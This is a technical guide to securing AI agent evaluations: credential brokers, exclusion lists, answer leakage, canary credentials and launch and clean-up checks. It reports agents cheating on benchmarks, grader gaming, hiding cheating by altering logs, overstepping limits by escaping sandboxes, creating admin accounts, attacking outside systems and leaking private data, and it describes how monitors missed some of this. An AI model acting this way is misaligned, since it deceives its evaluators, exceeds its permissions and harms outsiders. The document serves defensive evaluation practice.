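The first row is strong evidence, though the design makes this result expected because the agent never had the key. The third row provides no evidence that the broker prevents misuse, because no misuse succeeded without the broker either. The 95 percent interval for each system runs from zero to 3.7 percent. Those trials also used fixed prompts, which are much easier to withstand than an agent that probes for hours.

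Research on tokens has a similar gap. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, reports 100 attempts with expired tokens, 100 with altered tokens and 100 with tokens used for a tool outside their scope. The protocol rejected every attempt, but so did the checks on ordinary signed tokens. An agent that used a valid token for a harmful purpose within the token's scope would pass all of these checks.

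### Keeping the broker's authority small

The most serious objection to brokers is that they put valuable credentials in a service the agent can send requests to. OpenAI's package mirror, which also stood between agents and the internet, became a way out. Hartman points to LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers compromised it and added code that stole credentials from machines running the affected versions. By the estimate Hartman cites, the wider campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

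A broker can have far less authority than a general gateway. The broker built by Jin and colleagues constructs requests within narrow limits. They deliberately avoided a general forwarding service because an agent could use one to redirect requests or change their contents. For remote machines, the broker checks the machine's identity, then runs an approved command itself. It never gives the agent a connection that could sign other logins. An evaluation team should also stop the broker from automatically following a redirect to a destination that isn't on the list.

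Using separate brokers for the model API key, the mirror token and the tracker password limits the damage further, because an agent that takes over one broker gets only one credential. The benefit is smaller if all three brokers run the same software, since one flaw could let an agent take over all three, but a mistake in one broker's rules would still affect only one service. High-risk cyber evaluations should also use different brokers from ordinary coding tasks.

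Hartman divides the broker into a part that approves requests and a part that handles credentials. The approving part never receives a credential, and the credential-handling part accepts only signed approvals. An attacker who takes over the credential-handling part could still steal credentials while that part is using them. CNOE's *Data Model*, a specification for an agent platform, similarly requires a permission check before the system decrypts a stored credential.

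An agent may also try to persuade the broker. In Hartman's design, agents must give a reason for each request, but the reason is kept only for later investigation and the broker must not consider it. This rule is sensible for evaluations because a capable agent could write a convincing reason for almost anything. That is also why a language model shouldn't make the final decision on a request.

The broker works only if the agent can't bypass it, so the network has to block direct connections to the tracker. Otherwise, an agent that finds another user's password could log in directly. Jin and colleagues' broker also rejects requests that already contain a credential, so an agent can't use a stolen token through it. If the broker or its log fails, access should stop. Hartman warns that people under pressure may create undocumented ways around a failed broker, and recommends an emergency procedure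 that requires two people and expires after 30 minutes by default.

### How much delay a broker adds

Jin and colleagues' broker added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.208 milliseconds to a typical remote command, based on 500 measurements of each. *AIP*'s checks took an average of 2.351 milliseconds out of 2,749, or less than 0.1 percent. But Hartman rates the delay from a proxy as high, because each request makes two network trips instead of one. The broker's figures leave out most of that delay, because the broker and the services it called were local.

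This delay hardly matters for an agent. At three brokered requests a minute, a 6-hour run makes 1,080 requests. The prototype's web delay would add about 0.16 seconds to the run, and a broker on another machine that added 5 milliseconds per request would add 5.4 seconds. Generating the model's responses takes much longer. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), agents needed an average of 127 to 140 seconds to get data from a website with delegated access, and the variation between agents came mainly from the model's response time.

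The volume of data is a better reason to avoid a proxy. If 20 active runs each download 500 MB of libraries, the broker has to relay 10 GB. For the coding evaluation, the team could therefore use separate brokers for the tracker and the model's API, and let the sandboxes download packages directly from the mirror with a read-only token that lasts one hour and works only there.

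## Data an agent must never reach

The mirror token in the coding evaluation now lasts one hour and works at one service, but it still gives access to every package on the mirror. If one of those packages is a later version of a program that the agent has to repair, the agent can download the answer despite these limits. The team therefore also needs an exclusion list of the classes of data that no run may reach, whatever its task. The list covers indirect access too, so data that an agent could reach in three steps counts the same as a file in its home directory.

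### Seven classes and their exceptions

| Class | Harm if a run reaches it | Exception possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer data | The score no longer measures ability | No |
| Secret stores and signing keys | One discovery opens many services | No |
| Credentials of the monitoring system | The agent could silence the alarms | No |
| Workspaces of other runs | Runs pass on answers, credentials and plans | No |
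| Weights of unreleased models | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | No |
| Production, customer and personal data | Real people lose privacy, and live services may fail | Rarely |
| Outsiders' systems beyond the declared scope | People who never agreed to the test bear the damage | Only with the outsider's consent |

An agent must never reach the first five classes of data because a substitute would serve the evaluation just as well. A team can test whether an agent would raid a secret store by building one full of invented secrets. A dummy file can stand in for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To study cheating, a team can plant wrong answers, which also identify any agent that copies them. Agents meant to cooperate can use a dedicated message channel, without access to one another's files.

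Customer data and the live internet are harder to imitate, so an evaluation may sometimes justify using them. Tom, who launches the runs, shouldn't decide this himself, because he wants the results and other people carry most of the risk. The data source's owner and a member of the security team should both approve any use of internal data, and they should consult the privacy officer first if the data describes people. Only the organisation that runs an outside system can give permission to use it.

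An exception should name the evaluation, the data, the end date and the model. The model matters because a risk that was acceptable with one model may not be acceptable with its successor. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. After July's incident, it acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

### What the exclusions protect

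Monitoring credentials belong on the list even if they give access to nothing else of value. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read. An agent with credentials for the log store might have succeeded.

Letting agents read other runs' workspaces distorts evaluation results as well as weakening security. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in separate sandboxes used the shared message board, according to Greenblatt (2026). Suppose an agent in the coding evaluation has a 20 percent chance of solving a task, and five runs attempt it one after another. If each run can read the earlier ones' solutions, the fifth succeeds whenever any of the five would have succeeded alone, a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.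 The average success rate across all five is 46 percent, more than double the agent's real rate. The five runs that share a bug report through the broker could pass on solutions in its comments, so each should get its own copy of the report.

Model weights are easy to exclude when the harness calls the model through an API, because nothing in the sandbox needs to connect to the machines that store them. An agent is more likely to reach them through a staff account or an automated job. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Weights that anyone can download don't need protection, and some research tasks require them.

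Private data is very hard to recover after a leak. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Even when an agent behaves perfectly, the harness sends each file the agent opens to the model provider and usually saves it in the transcript, so one customer record can end up in three places.

An agent can also reach an outsider's system by mistake. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Test targets should use names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

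### How answers get within reach

Answer data consists of reference solutions, hidden tests, grading code and flags, the secret strings that an agent submits to prove it has broken into a target. It is the hardest class to exclude, since the grader needs it and often works close to the agent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) groups leaks by where the shortcut enters the evaluation. The coding evaluation could have all five kinds:

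- Answer source: the bucket keeps each reference solution in the same folder as the faulty program.
- Hidden state: a file in the sandbox lists the outputs that the hidden tests expect.
- Generation mechanism: the team created the faults with a script, and an agent that reads the script can reverse them.
- Interaction feedback: a submission tool names the hidden tests that failed, so an agent can work out their contents by trial and error.
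- Evaluation pipeline: the grader takes its verdict from a file that the agent can edit.

If the faults come from real software, somebody has already fixed them. The fix may be in the program's version history, in a newer release on the package mirror, or in the comment that closed the bug report. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave agents internet access so that they could install packages. It found that OpenAI's o3 model used this access to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read the source code. In another evaluation, agents found a flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

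The team should therefore replace each program's history with a single version, limit the mirror to releases from before the fix, and remove later comments from the bug reports. It also has to consider when files enter the container. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that an agent can generally read anything placed in the container image, and describes a benchmark that copies its tests in only just before running them. It is safer still to copy the agent's finished work into a fresh sandbox and score it there, because a program the agent left running in the original container could read the tests when they arrive.

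Some tasks require giving the agent limited access to the answer. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs, but it found a flaw in the set-up, got the original, copied it into its submission and was rewarded for the copy in training. It is best to run this kind of reference program on a separate machine with nothing else on it, and to assume that the agent will attack it.

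### How often agents cheat

CAISI and AISI have both looked for cheating in their own agent evaluations, but they counted different things. Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is built. They used language models to search CAISI's old transcripts, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating. The two main types were solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automated scoring without doing the task.

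AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers any action outside a task's scope or rules that an agent takes as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it works. A language model monitor reviewed each run's reasoning and actions. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for the five models, from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

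A third study, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, comes from Cursor, a company that makes coding agents. Jain had an agent audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bugs from public software. The auditing agent couldn't see whether a run had passed.

| Study | Evaluation | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, hacking challenges | Solved with answers found online | 0.3% of runs |
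| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified, software faults | Solved by reading newer code | 0.1% of runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Passed by gaming the tests | 0.2% of runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench, known vulnerabilities | Solved by crashing the server another way | 4.8% of runs |
| AISI | Cyber challenges | Attempts, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Fix retrieved, not worked out | 63% of successful runs |

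CAISI's low figures are averages over several models, most of which never cheated successfully. All the test gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, in 5 of its 498 attempts, or 1 percent. CAISI also found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Both institutes treat their figures as lower bounds.

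The models in CAISI's study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to be better at finding answers. Jain reran the tests after removing the version history and blocking all network access except to approved package registries. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point, but Opus 4.8's fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. GPT models generally showed smaller drops. Cursor has a private benchmark to promote, but its own model's score fell the most, so the result is hard to dismiss as marketing. The same set-up can therefore leak very little with one model and badly with a newer one.

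AISI, by contrast, found no clear link between capability and how often models tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. Both findings can be true if newer models try to cheat no more often than older ones but succeed more often when they try.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 percent of the cases where it cheated.

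### What a leaked answer does to the score

Suppose an agent can solve a fraction p of the tasks by itself, and finds the answer in a fraction c of runs, regardless of whether it needed it. Then

measured score = p + c(1 − p)

If c is 10 percent, an agent that can solve 60 percent of the tasks scores 64 percent, a fairly small error. An agent that can solve only 5 percent scores 14.5 percent, nearly three times its real ability. Leaks therefore distort results most on hard tasks, which testers use to detect new abilities.

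Many retrieved answers make no difference to the score, because the agent could have solved the task anyway. In Jain's study, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points (63 percent), but closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14.1 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have worked out roughly three quarters of those fixes on its own. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate access to documentation, so cheating may have added less than 14.1 points.

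Correcting a score is difficult once the agent has reached data it should not have. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model repeatedly obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
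| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the runs as either failures or successes requires an assumption about whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

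Cheating also makes comparisons between models unfair. CAISI's *Background* to its study points out that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely. A buyer comparing two scores might choose the model that was better at finding the answer file.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Agents have the most reason to look for answer data when they can't solve the task. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700).

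Nobody has established how many of the 198 tasks are impossible and how many are just very hard. ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. The agents also had unusually large allowances for reasoning, and OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Task difficulty was therefore one cause among several, but AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale when a misconfigured challenge was impossible to solve. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

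OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the company's agents already had the correct flag, because ExploitGym's public code made it easy to work out. Some had also read the published description of the grader, which required proof that the agent had used the intended vulnerability. They kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to meet that requirement. OpenAI's own grader never checked for that proof, so the extra effort couldn't have raised their scores.

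This is a good reason to classify grading code as answer data, even if it contains no solutions. It is also a reason to generate a new random flag for each run, so that nobody can derive it from public code. Before the coding evaluation starts, the team should run each reference solution against its hidden tests and withdraw any of the 40 tasks whose solution fails.

### Answers on the web and in the model's memory

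Once an answer is public, the team can block some routes to it but can't remove it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web while answering medical questions. It distinguished three grades of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older exam set, agents found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Agents that found a leaked answer were right more than 95 percent of the time, however hard the medical task. In a separate check on another exam set, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions.

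The effect on overall scores was much smaller, at most 4 percent, because the agents could answer many of those questions without help. *Glasseek* (2026) reports a similar pattern for general research questions. It describes filters that block known benchmark sites, addresses that contain a benchmark's name, and searches for either. With these filters and tighter file permissions, the scores of five research agents fell by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points.

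Blocklists miss undiscovered copies of answers. Wang and colleagues found exam answers on forums, teaching websites and question banks, as well as on sites that host datasets. A list of permitted sites is safer, but some permitted sites may still contain an answer.

Access rules can't remove what a model learned in training. With no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 percent of the questions in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, according to *Glasseek*. A group of smaller open models averaged 1.5 percent. Some of those answers may come from broad knowledge rather than memorised test questions, but either way the agent didn't need the research the benchmark is meant to measure. A team can run its tasks once without any tools and report that score as a baseline. For the coding evaluation, the better remedy is to use faults from private software, or new faults that the team introduces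 and never publishes.

### Ranking the ways to keep data out

| Rank | Method | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data is not there | A forgotten copy, or an answer that the agent can derive or remember |
| 2 | No network path leads to it | A shared service that passes requests on, or a wrong setting |
| 3 | The run has no permission | A stronger credential, or a flaw in the service |
| 4 | The data is encrypted and the key is elsewhere | A key that turns out to be within reach |
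| 5 | The prompt tells the agent to keep out | An agent that misreads, forgets or ignores the instruction |

Keeping the data out of the agent's environment comes first because it doesn't depend on any software working correctly. But teams tend to assume too easily that the data is absent. Deleted files can survive in image layers, version histories and caches, so somebody has to check for them there.

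Data that has to exist somewhere can be protected by giving the agent no network path to it. This protection failed at OpenAI because the sandboxes could still use a package mirror that had its own connection. The company now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so a single wrong setting shouldn't open a route.

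Permissions are a weaker protection because the agent can already send requests to the service that enforces them. One flaw in that service, or one administrator token in an old log, is enough to give the agent access to the data. Permissions are still worth narrowing, since in most runs the agent will never find either.

How well encryption protects data depends on where the key is kept. Hidden tests can be stored safely in the bucket if only the grader has the key and uses it after the agent has stopped. The mirror's signing key at OpenAI was encrypted, but earlier agents had left the means of decrypting it in the same readable storage. Encryption doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file, or from copying it and opening it later if the key leaks. It works best combined with one of the first three methods.

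Instructions come last, but they take almost no effort to write and can have a large effect. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet, because it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Instructions can also be too broad. CAISI once used a prompt that banned looking up any further details of a vulnerability, although the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new wording, which permits looking up the source code but forbids looking up detailed analyses and exploit code.

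Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment, also applies to the exclusion list. When its models saw evidence in July that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing the prompt's claim that they were in a simulation. If an agent finds other reports in the tracker, the instruction "Do not open any bug report except 312" still applies, but the claim "There are no other bug reports" is false and may suggest that the others are part of the exercise.

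An agent can stop respecting even a clear limit during a long run. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Instructions should therefore never be the only protection for anything on the exclusion list.

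### Substitutes for real data

One of the coding evaluation's 40 tasks needs a customer database. The team can replace the real database with synthetic records, which don't describe real people, or with a masked copy, made by removing or changing the names and other identifying details in the real records.

The simplest synthetic records are generated from rules, such as a random name, a valid postcode and between one and ten orders. They carry almost no privacy risk, but they may lack the irregularities of real data. If a fault appears only when a surname contains an apostrophe or a birthday falls on 29 February, an agent could fail to reproduce it for reasons unrelated to its ability. Someone who knows the real database should list such oddities so that the team can add them. A statistical model trained on the real records will reproduce more of these irregularities, but it may also reproduce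 some of the real records.

Masked copies keep the oddities and the links between tables, provided that each customer gets the same replacement name everywhere. The danger is re-identification, which means working out who a record describes from the details that remain. Suppose the database has 50,000 customers spread evenly over 500 postcodes, so that 100 people share each postcode, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. The chance that none of a customer's 99 neighbours in the database has the same date of birth is

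(1 − 1/21,915)⁹⁹ ≈ 99.5 percent

Nearly every customer is therefore unique by postcode and date of birth, even with the name removed. If the team keeps only the year of birth, a customer's chance of being unique falls to (59/60)⁹⁹, or 19 percent, which still leaves about 9,500 people unique. With ten-year age bands, almost nobody is unique. Other columns, such as order dates, can make people unique again, so the team has to consider all columns together. An agent with web access could do the matching itself.

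Free text is harder to mask than columns. A bug report may mention a customer in the middle of a sentence, and replacing the "name" column won't remove that mention. Writing 40 new bug reports is usually easier than cleaning 40 old ones. With either method, the team should make the copy outside the evaluation's network and keep both the original and the table that links real names to replacements outside that network.

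Data-protection law applies to testing as it does to any other use of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis for the test, and the test's purpose must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It must also use no more data than necessary, keep it secure, and delete it once it is no longer needed for the test. Masked records generally remain personal data for an organisation that can link them back to people, but the law does not cover truly anonymous records. If the harness sends personal data to an outside model provider, the organisation normally needs a contract that covers that processing.

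In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a test database kept by Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company. Digi had copied customer data into it after a server fault and left it there until an ethical hacker got in. The court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but that Digi couldn't keep the copy for longer than this work required. Other countries' rules differ, so the privacy officer should check which ones apply before anyone makes a copy.

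### Realistic data and live internet access

Some evaluators argue that heavy restrictions make tests understate what a model can do. AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and because it wanted to know what the models could really do. If an offline test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. CAISI accepts that full internet access is necessary for some tasks and the most realistic condition for others. In its own cyber evaluations, agents used the internet legitimately to install packages, read documentation and consult a public database of factored numbers.

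*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* favors giving agents unrestricted access inside the sandbox, because limited permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways. It still requires the environment to resist cheating, and cites an audit in which more than 15 percent of the tasks in five public benchmarks did not resist it. Jain adds that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses a codebase's history and surroundings, so removing that material would remove part of the task.

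An agent in an artificial environment may take less care if it decides that everything around it is fake. This is dangerous if the isolation fails and the agent reaches a real system.

However, AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. Open access is also supposed to help evaluators measure the upper limit of a model's ability, but if the agent downloads the answer, its score doesn't measure that ability.

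Realism is a better reason to give an agent access to particular resources than to the whole internet. An agent that needs documentation can use a saved copy, and one that needs packages can use a mirror with fixed versions. Without the wider internet, the agent can't find something that nobody anticipated, but this matters mainly when an evaluation tests open-ended research or attacks.

The institutions have moved towards this position. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites for cyber evaluations. OpenAI limits high-risk workloads to a cached internet service for specific workflows, and permits live fetching in other research only case by case. AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks and now requires a justification for internet access.

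There is no good reason to exempt the coding evaluation, because its agents need only libraries, one bug report and the faulty program, all of which the team can supply. If Tom suspects the restrictions are lowering the agents' scores, he can repeat the 40 tasks with a saved copy of the public documentation and compare the results.

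## Checking the inventory before, during and after a run

The coding evaluation's inventory now has owners and end dates, and the team has an exclusion list, but these records may be out of date. Somebody may have edited a setup script, restored a backup or widened a permission since the team wrote them. The team therefore has to compare the inventory with the real environment shortly before any agent starts, watch for new credentials while the agents work, and remove whatever the agents leave behind.

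### Comparing two lists before launch

The launch check compares an expected list with an observed one. The expected list is the inventory. To produce the observed list, the harness repeats the searches that built the inventory, above all the search of an idle sandbox. A run may start only if it meets five conditions:

1. Everything observed is on the expected list.
2. Everything expected is present and works.
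3. Every entry has an owner who still works there and can revoke or close it.
4. Every credential expires near the end of the run, or near the end of the evaluation if several runs share it.
5. Nothing on the exclusion list is within reach of anything observed.

The comparison has to include permissions as well as names. A check that compared only names would have passed OpenAI's "reader" credential, which could also write files.

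The second condition matters even though a missing credential can't leak, because an agent whose proper tool is broken tends to look for another. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get internet access through the package mirror, one of the few tools it had.

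Amina can test the launch check by introducing a fault while no agent is running. Suppose she turns the default cluster token back on for task 23 without telling Tom. The harness starts one idle sandbox for each of the 40 tasks. Of these, 39 match the inventory, and the table shows the one that does not.

| Entry | Expected | Observed for task 23 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror token | Read only, expires in 1 hour | Same | Pass |
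| Signed link to task files | Task 23 only, expires in 7 hours | Same | Pass |
| Model API | Works through the broker, no key in the sandbox | Same | Pass |
| Issue tracker | Works through the broker, no password in the sandbox | Same | Pass |
| Default cluster token | Absent | Present in a mounted file | Block |

The harness blocks the five runs of task 23. Tom should hold back the other 195 runs until somebody explains the difference, because whatever changed one task's settings could change others. If the harness had inspected only five random sandboxes out of the 40, it would have had a 12.5 percent chance of catching the fault.

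An unexpected item should block the run immediately, but the check should retry a missing item a few times because services sometimes fail briefly. If each run tests four expected entries and each test fails by chance once in a thousand attempts, the probability of blocking at least one of 200 runs without retries is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

The last runs start about 54 hours after the first, so the harness should also repeat a short version of the check in each run's sandbox before starting the agent. OpenAI warns that confirming security guarantees once isn't enough, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

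### Testing that forbidden requests fail

The two lists can match even if a service doesn't enforce its own rules. In a negative test, the team tries something forbidden and expects a refusal. For the coding evaluation, a script in an idle sandbox could try to:

- connect to an outside address that the organisation controls
- open bug report 88 through the broker
- publish a package with the mirror token
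- open another task's files with the signed link
- download a package with an expired mirror token.

If a control fails, the script's request will succeed, so the tests should use dummy targets with the same permissions as the real ones, such as a harmless bug report and an empty package.

A refusal can also be misleading. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested defences against agents running on small language models in a purpose-built lab. In one test, no agent exported the protected records, but all 90 of their export requests had gone to an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed even without the defences.

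Each negative test therefore needs a matching request that should succeed. If the broker refuses to open the dummy bug report, Mei should confirm that she can open it from her own account. Ghifiardi made a similar comparison in a cloud test by giving the attacking program a valid token. The token worked until the attacker logged in to a decoy server, when the system rejected it. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests afterwards, so the system hadn't blocked everyone.

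Scripts test only the routes that someone thought to include, so they don't replace the supervised escape tests that Anthropic asks its partners to run. It recommends doing those tests at length before an evaluation with hundreds or thousands of runs. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work.

### Where to put canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake credential that opens nothing and raises an alarm when used. Ghifiardi measured what a canary adds to ordinary security. An agent was prompted to export records from a mock service and told where to look. In the first version, a debugging page showed the real key. The second version had no debugging page, and in the third the page had a canary on it.

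| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | System cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 sessions |
| Removed | 0 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 sessions |
| Shows a canary | 0 of 20 sessions | 19 of 20 sessions |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The canary added no measurable protection, but it did identify the agent that had used a forbidden credential, which removing the page could not do. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

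In two earlier sessions with a somewhat larger model, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the route to a real leaked key. The agent ignored them, used the real key and finished in six requests. Two sessions are weak evidence, but it is plausible that an agent with a working key has no reason to explore. So the team should put canaries where an agent would look when it is stuck, or where the team once found a real credential. In the coding evaluation, good places are the old backup's location on the mirror and the home directory of each sandbox.

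The canary also has to belong to a service the run can connect to. A fake AWS key in an offline sandbox will never raise an alarm at AWS, because the agent's request can't get there. A fake mirror token will work if the mirror reports attempts to use it. The team has to add the canaries to the expected list too, or the launch check will block every run.

Each run should have its own canary credential. If run 112 uses the canary from run 57's sandbox, the team learns that credentials are passing between runs. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, recommends a separate canary for each code repository to show where an intruder got in. The company reports that a canary AWS key was the main signal of a real intrusion, which its staff contained within minutes.

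*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching someone who picks one credential at random from m real ones and k canaries. If the alarm always works, the chance is

k / (m + k)

Five canaries among 50 real secrets would catch 9 percent of single attempts. An agent that tried ten different credentials from that collection would have a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one canary. If the team has removed every real stray credential from a sandbox, any stray credential an agent tries there will be a canary.

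The formula assumes that the agent can't recognise the canaries. An unusual prefix, length or checksum could make them easy to spot, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise and avoid honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders. Tracebit, a company that promotes automated canaries, recommends short-lived ones because they resemble the credentials modern systems use and shorten the period investigators have to examine. In an evaluation with one-hour tokens, a canary valid for a year would look out of place.

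### What an alarm means

An alarm means something tried the canary credential, which isn't always an attack. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its prompt but used the canary instead, and lost its access. A secret scanner that tests the credentials it finds would also set off the alarm. The best first response is to pause the run and read its transcript, since a pause is easy to reverse. If no alarm sounds, the agent may have behaved well, or it may have missed the canary or recognised it as one.

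Canaries can also distort an evaluation. An agent may waste some of its limited time on a credential that leads nowhere, or act more cautiously because it suspects a trap. Human testers have done the same, including a penetration tester quoted by the security news site Dark Reading, who became "very hesitant to use credentials gained during an engagement" because of canaries. In hacking challenges, the intended solution may involve trying a password found along the way, so a badly placed canary could end a good attempt.

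Tom should therefore separate the runs that a canary ended from ordinary failures when he reports the results. He can also repeat the 40 tasks without canaries and compare the scores, although 40 runs would reveal only a large effect.

### New tokens, new accounts and first uses

The launch check can't find credentials created during a run, so the team should watch the services' logs for new tokens, new accounts and the first unexpected use of a credential.

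The team can calculate how many new tokens to expect. The harness replaces each mirror token every 45 minutes, so a 6-hour run needs eight tokens and the whole evaluation needs 1,600. All the requests should come from the harness, and any token that the mirror issues to anyone else needs an explanation. The team should expect no new accounts, because the broker uses one existing account on the tracker.

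Agents created administrator accounts on the mirror on 26 June. With an alert for new administrators, OpenAI could have learned of them that day, nine days before responders found evidence of one. Responders deleted another administrator account about eight hours after it was created on 19 July.

An alert on each token's first use would go off 1,600 times, because every token in the evaluation is new. The team should instead compare each use with the token's inventory record, which lists its run and permitted operations, and send an alert when they don't match. If run 57's token is used from run 112's sandbox, the alert should go off even if the request is for an ordinary download.

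An organisation's own logs won't include accounts on other companies' services. In the incident involving PyPI, the Python package registry, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had registered an account there with a disposable email address. Network records can help here. AISI's first warning in July was data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

Some monitors check the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. However, Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Account logs are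 a useful second source of evidence because they record a new account regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### Who can stop the run

Amina, Tom and the owner of the affected data source can each stop access, but agents may act before any of them reads the alert. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, three agents used a canary between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it. In the cloud test, the automated system refused the attacker's next request about a third of a second after the login to the decoy server began.

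The harness should pause a run automatically when it detects a used canary, an unexpected token or a new account. The person on duty then decides whether to resume that run, end it or stop all 200 runs. If nobody responds within 30 minutes, the harness should stop the whole evaluation.

OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end evaluations when staff don't answer an alert. It is also developing tools to stop every evaluation that uses a given task or type of agent, which would help when responders don't yet know which run caused the problem. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of its alert.

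### Cleaning up after a run

Clean-up can destroy evidence, so the harness should first copy the logs and transcript to storage that the run can't change. When OpenAI took its compromised mirror offline in July, it preserved the mirror's storage.

The harness then revokes everything services issued to the run. It should get the list from the services, because its own records won't include a token the agent requested. AWS also advises teams to check access logs for unauthorised use of test credentials and to review test logs for actions outside the agreed scope.

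Next, Amina compares the accounts on each service with an export from before the first run. She also has to compare permissions and keys, because an agent can add a key to an existing account without creating a new account. Agents may also have created things other than accounts. Besides the 22 administrator accounts, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

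Shared caches are harder to clean. The signing key that OpenAI's agents reused on 19 July came from a readable part of the mirror's cache. Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in the cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had used the image, but a search for passwords would not have detected the replacement. Rebuilding the cache from trusted originals is therefore safer than deleting only the files that look suspicious.

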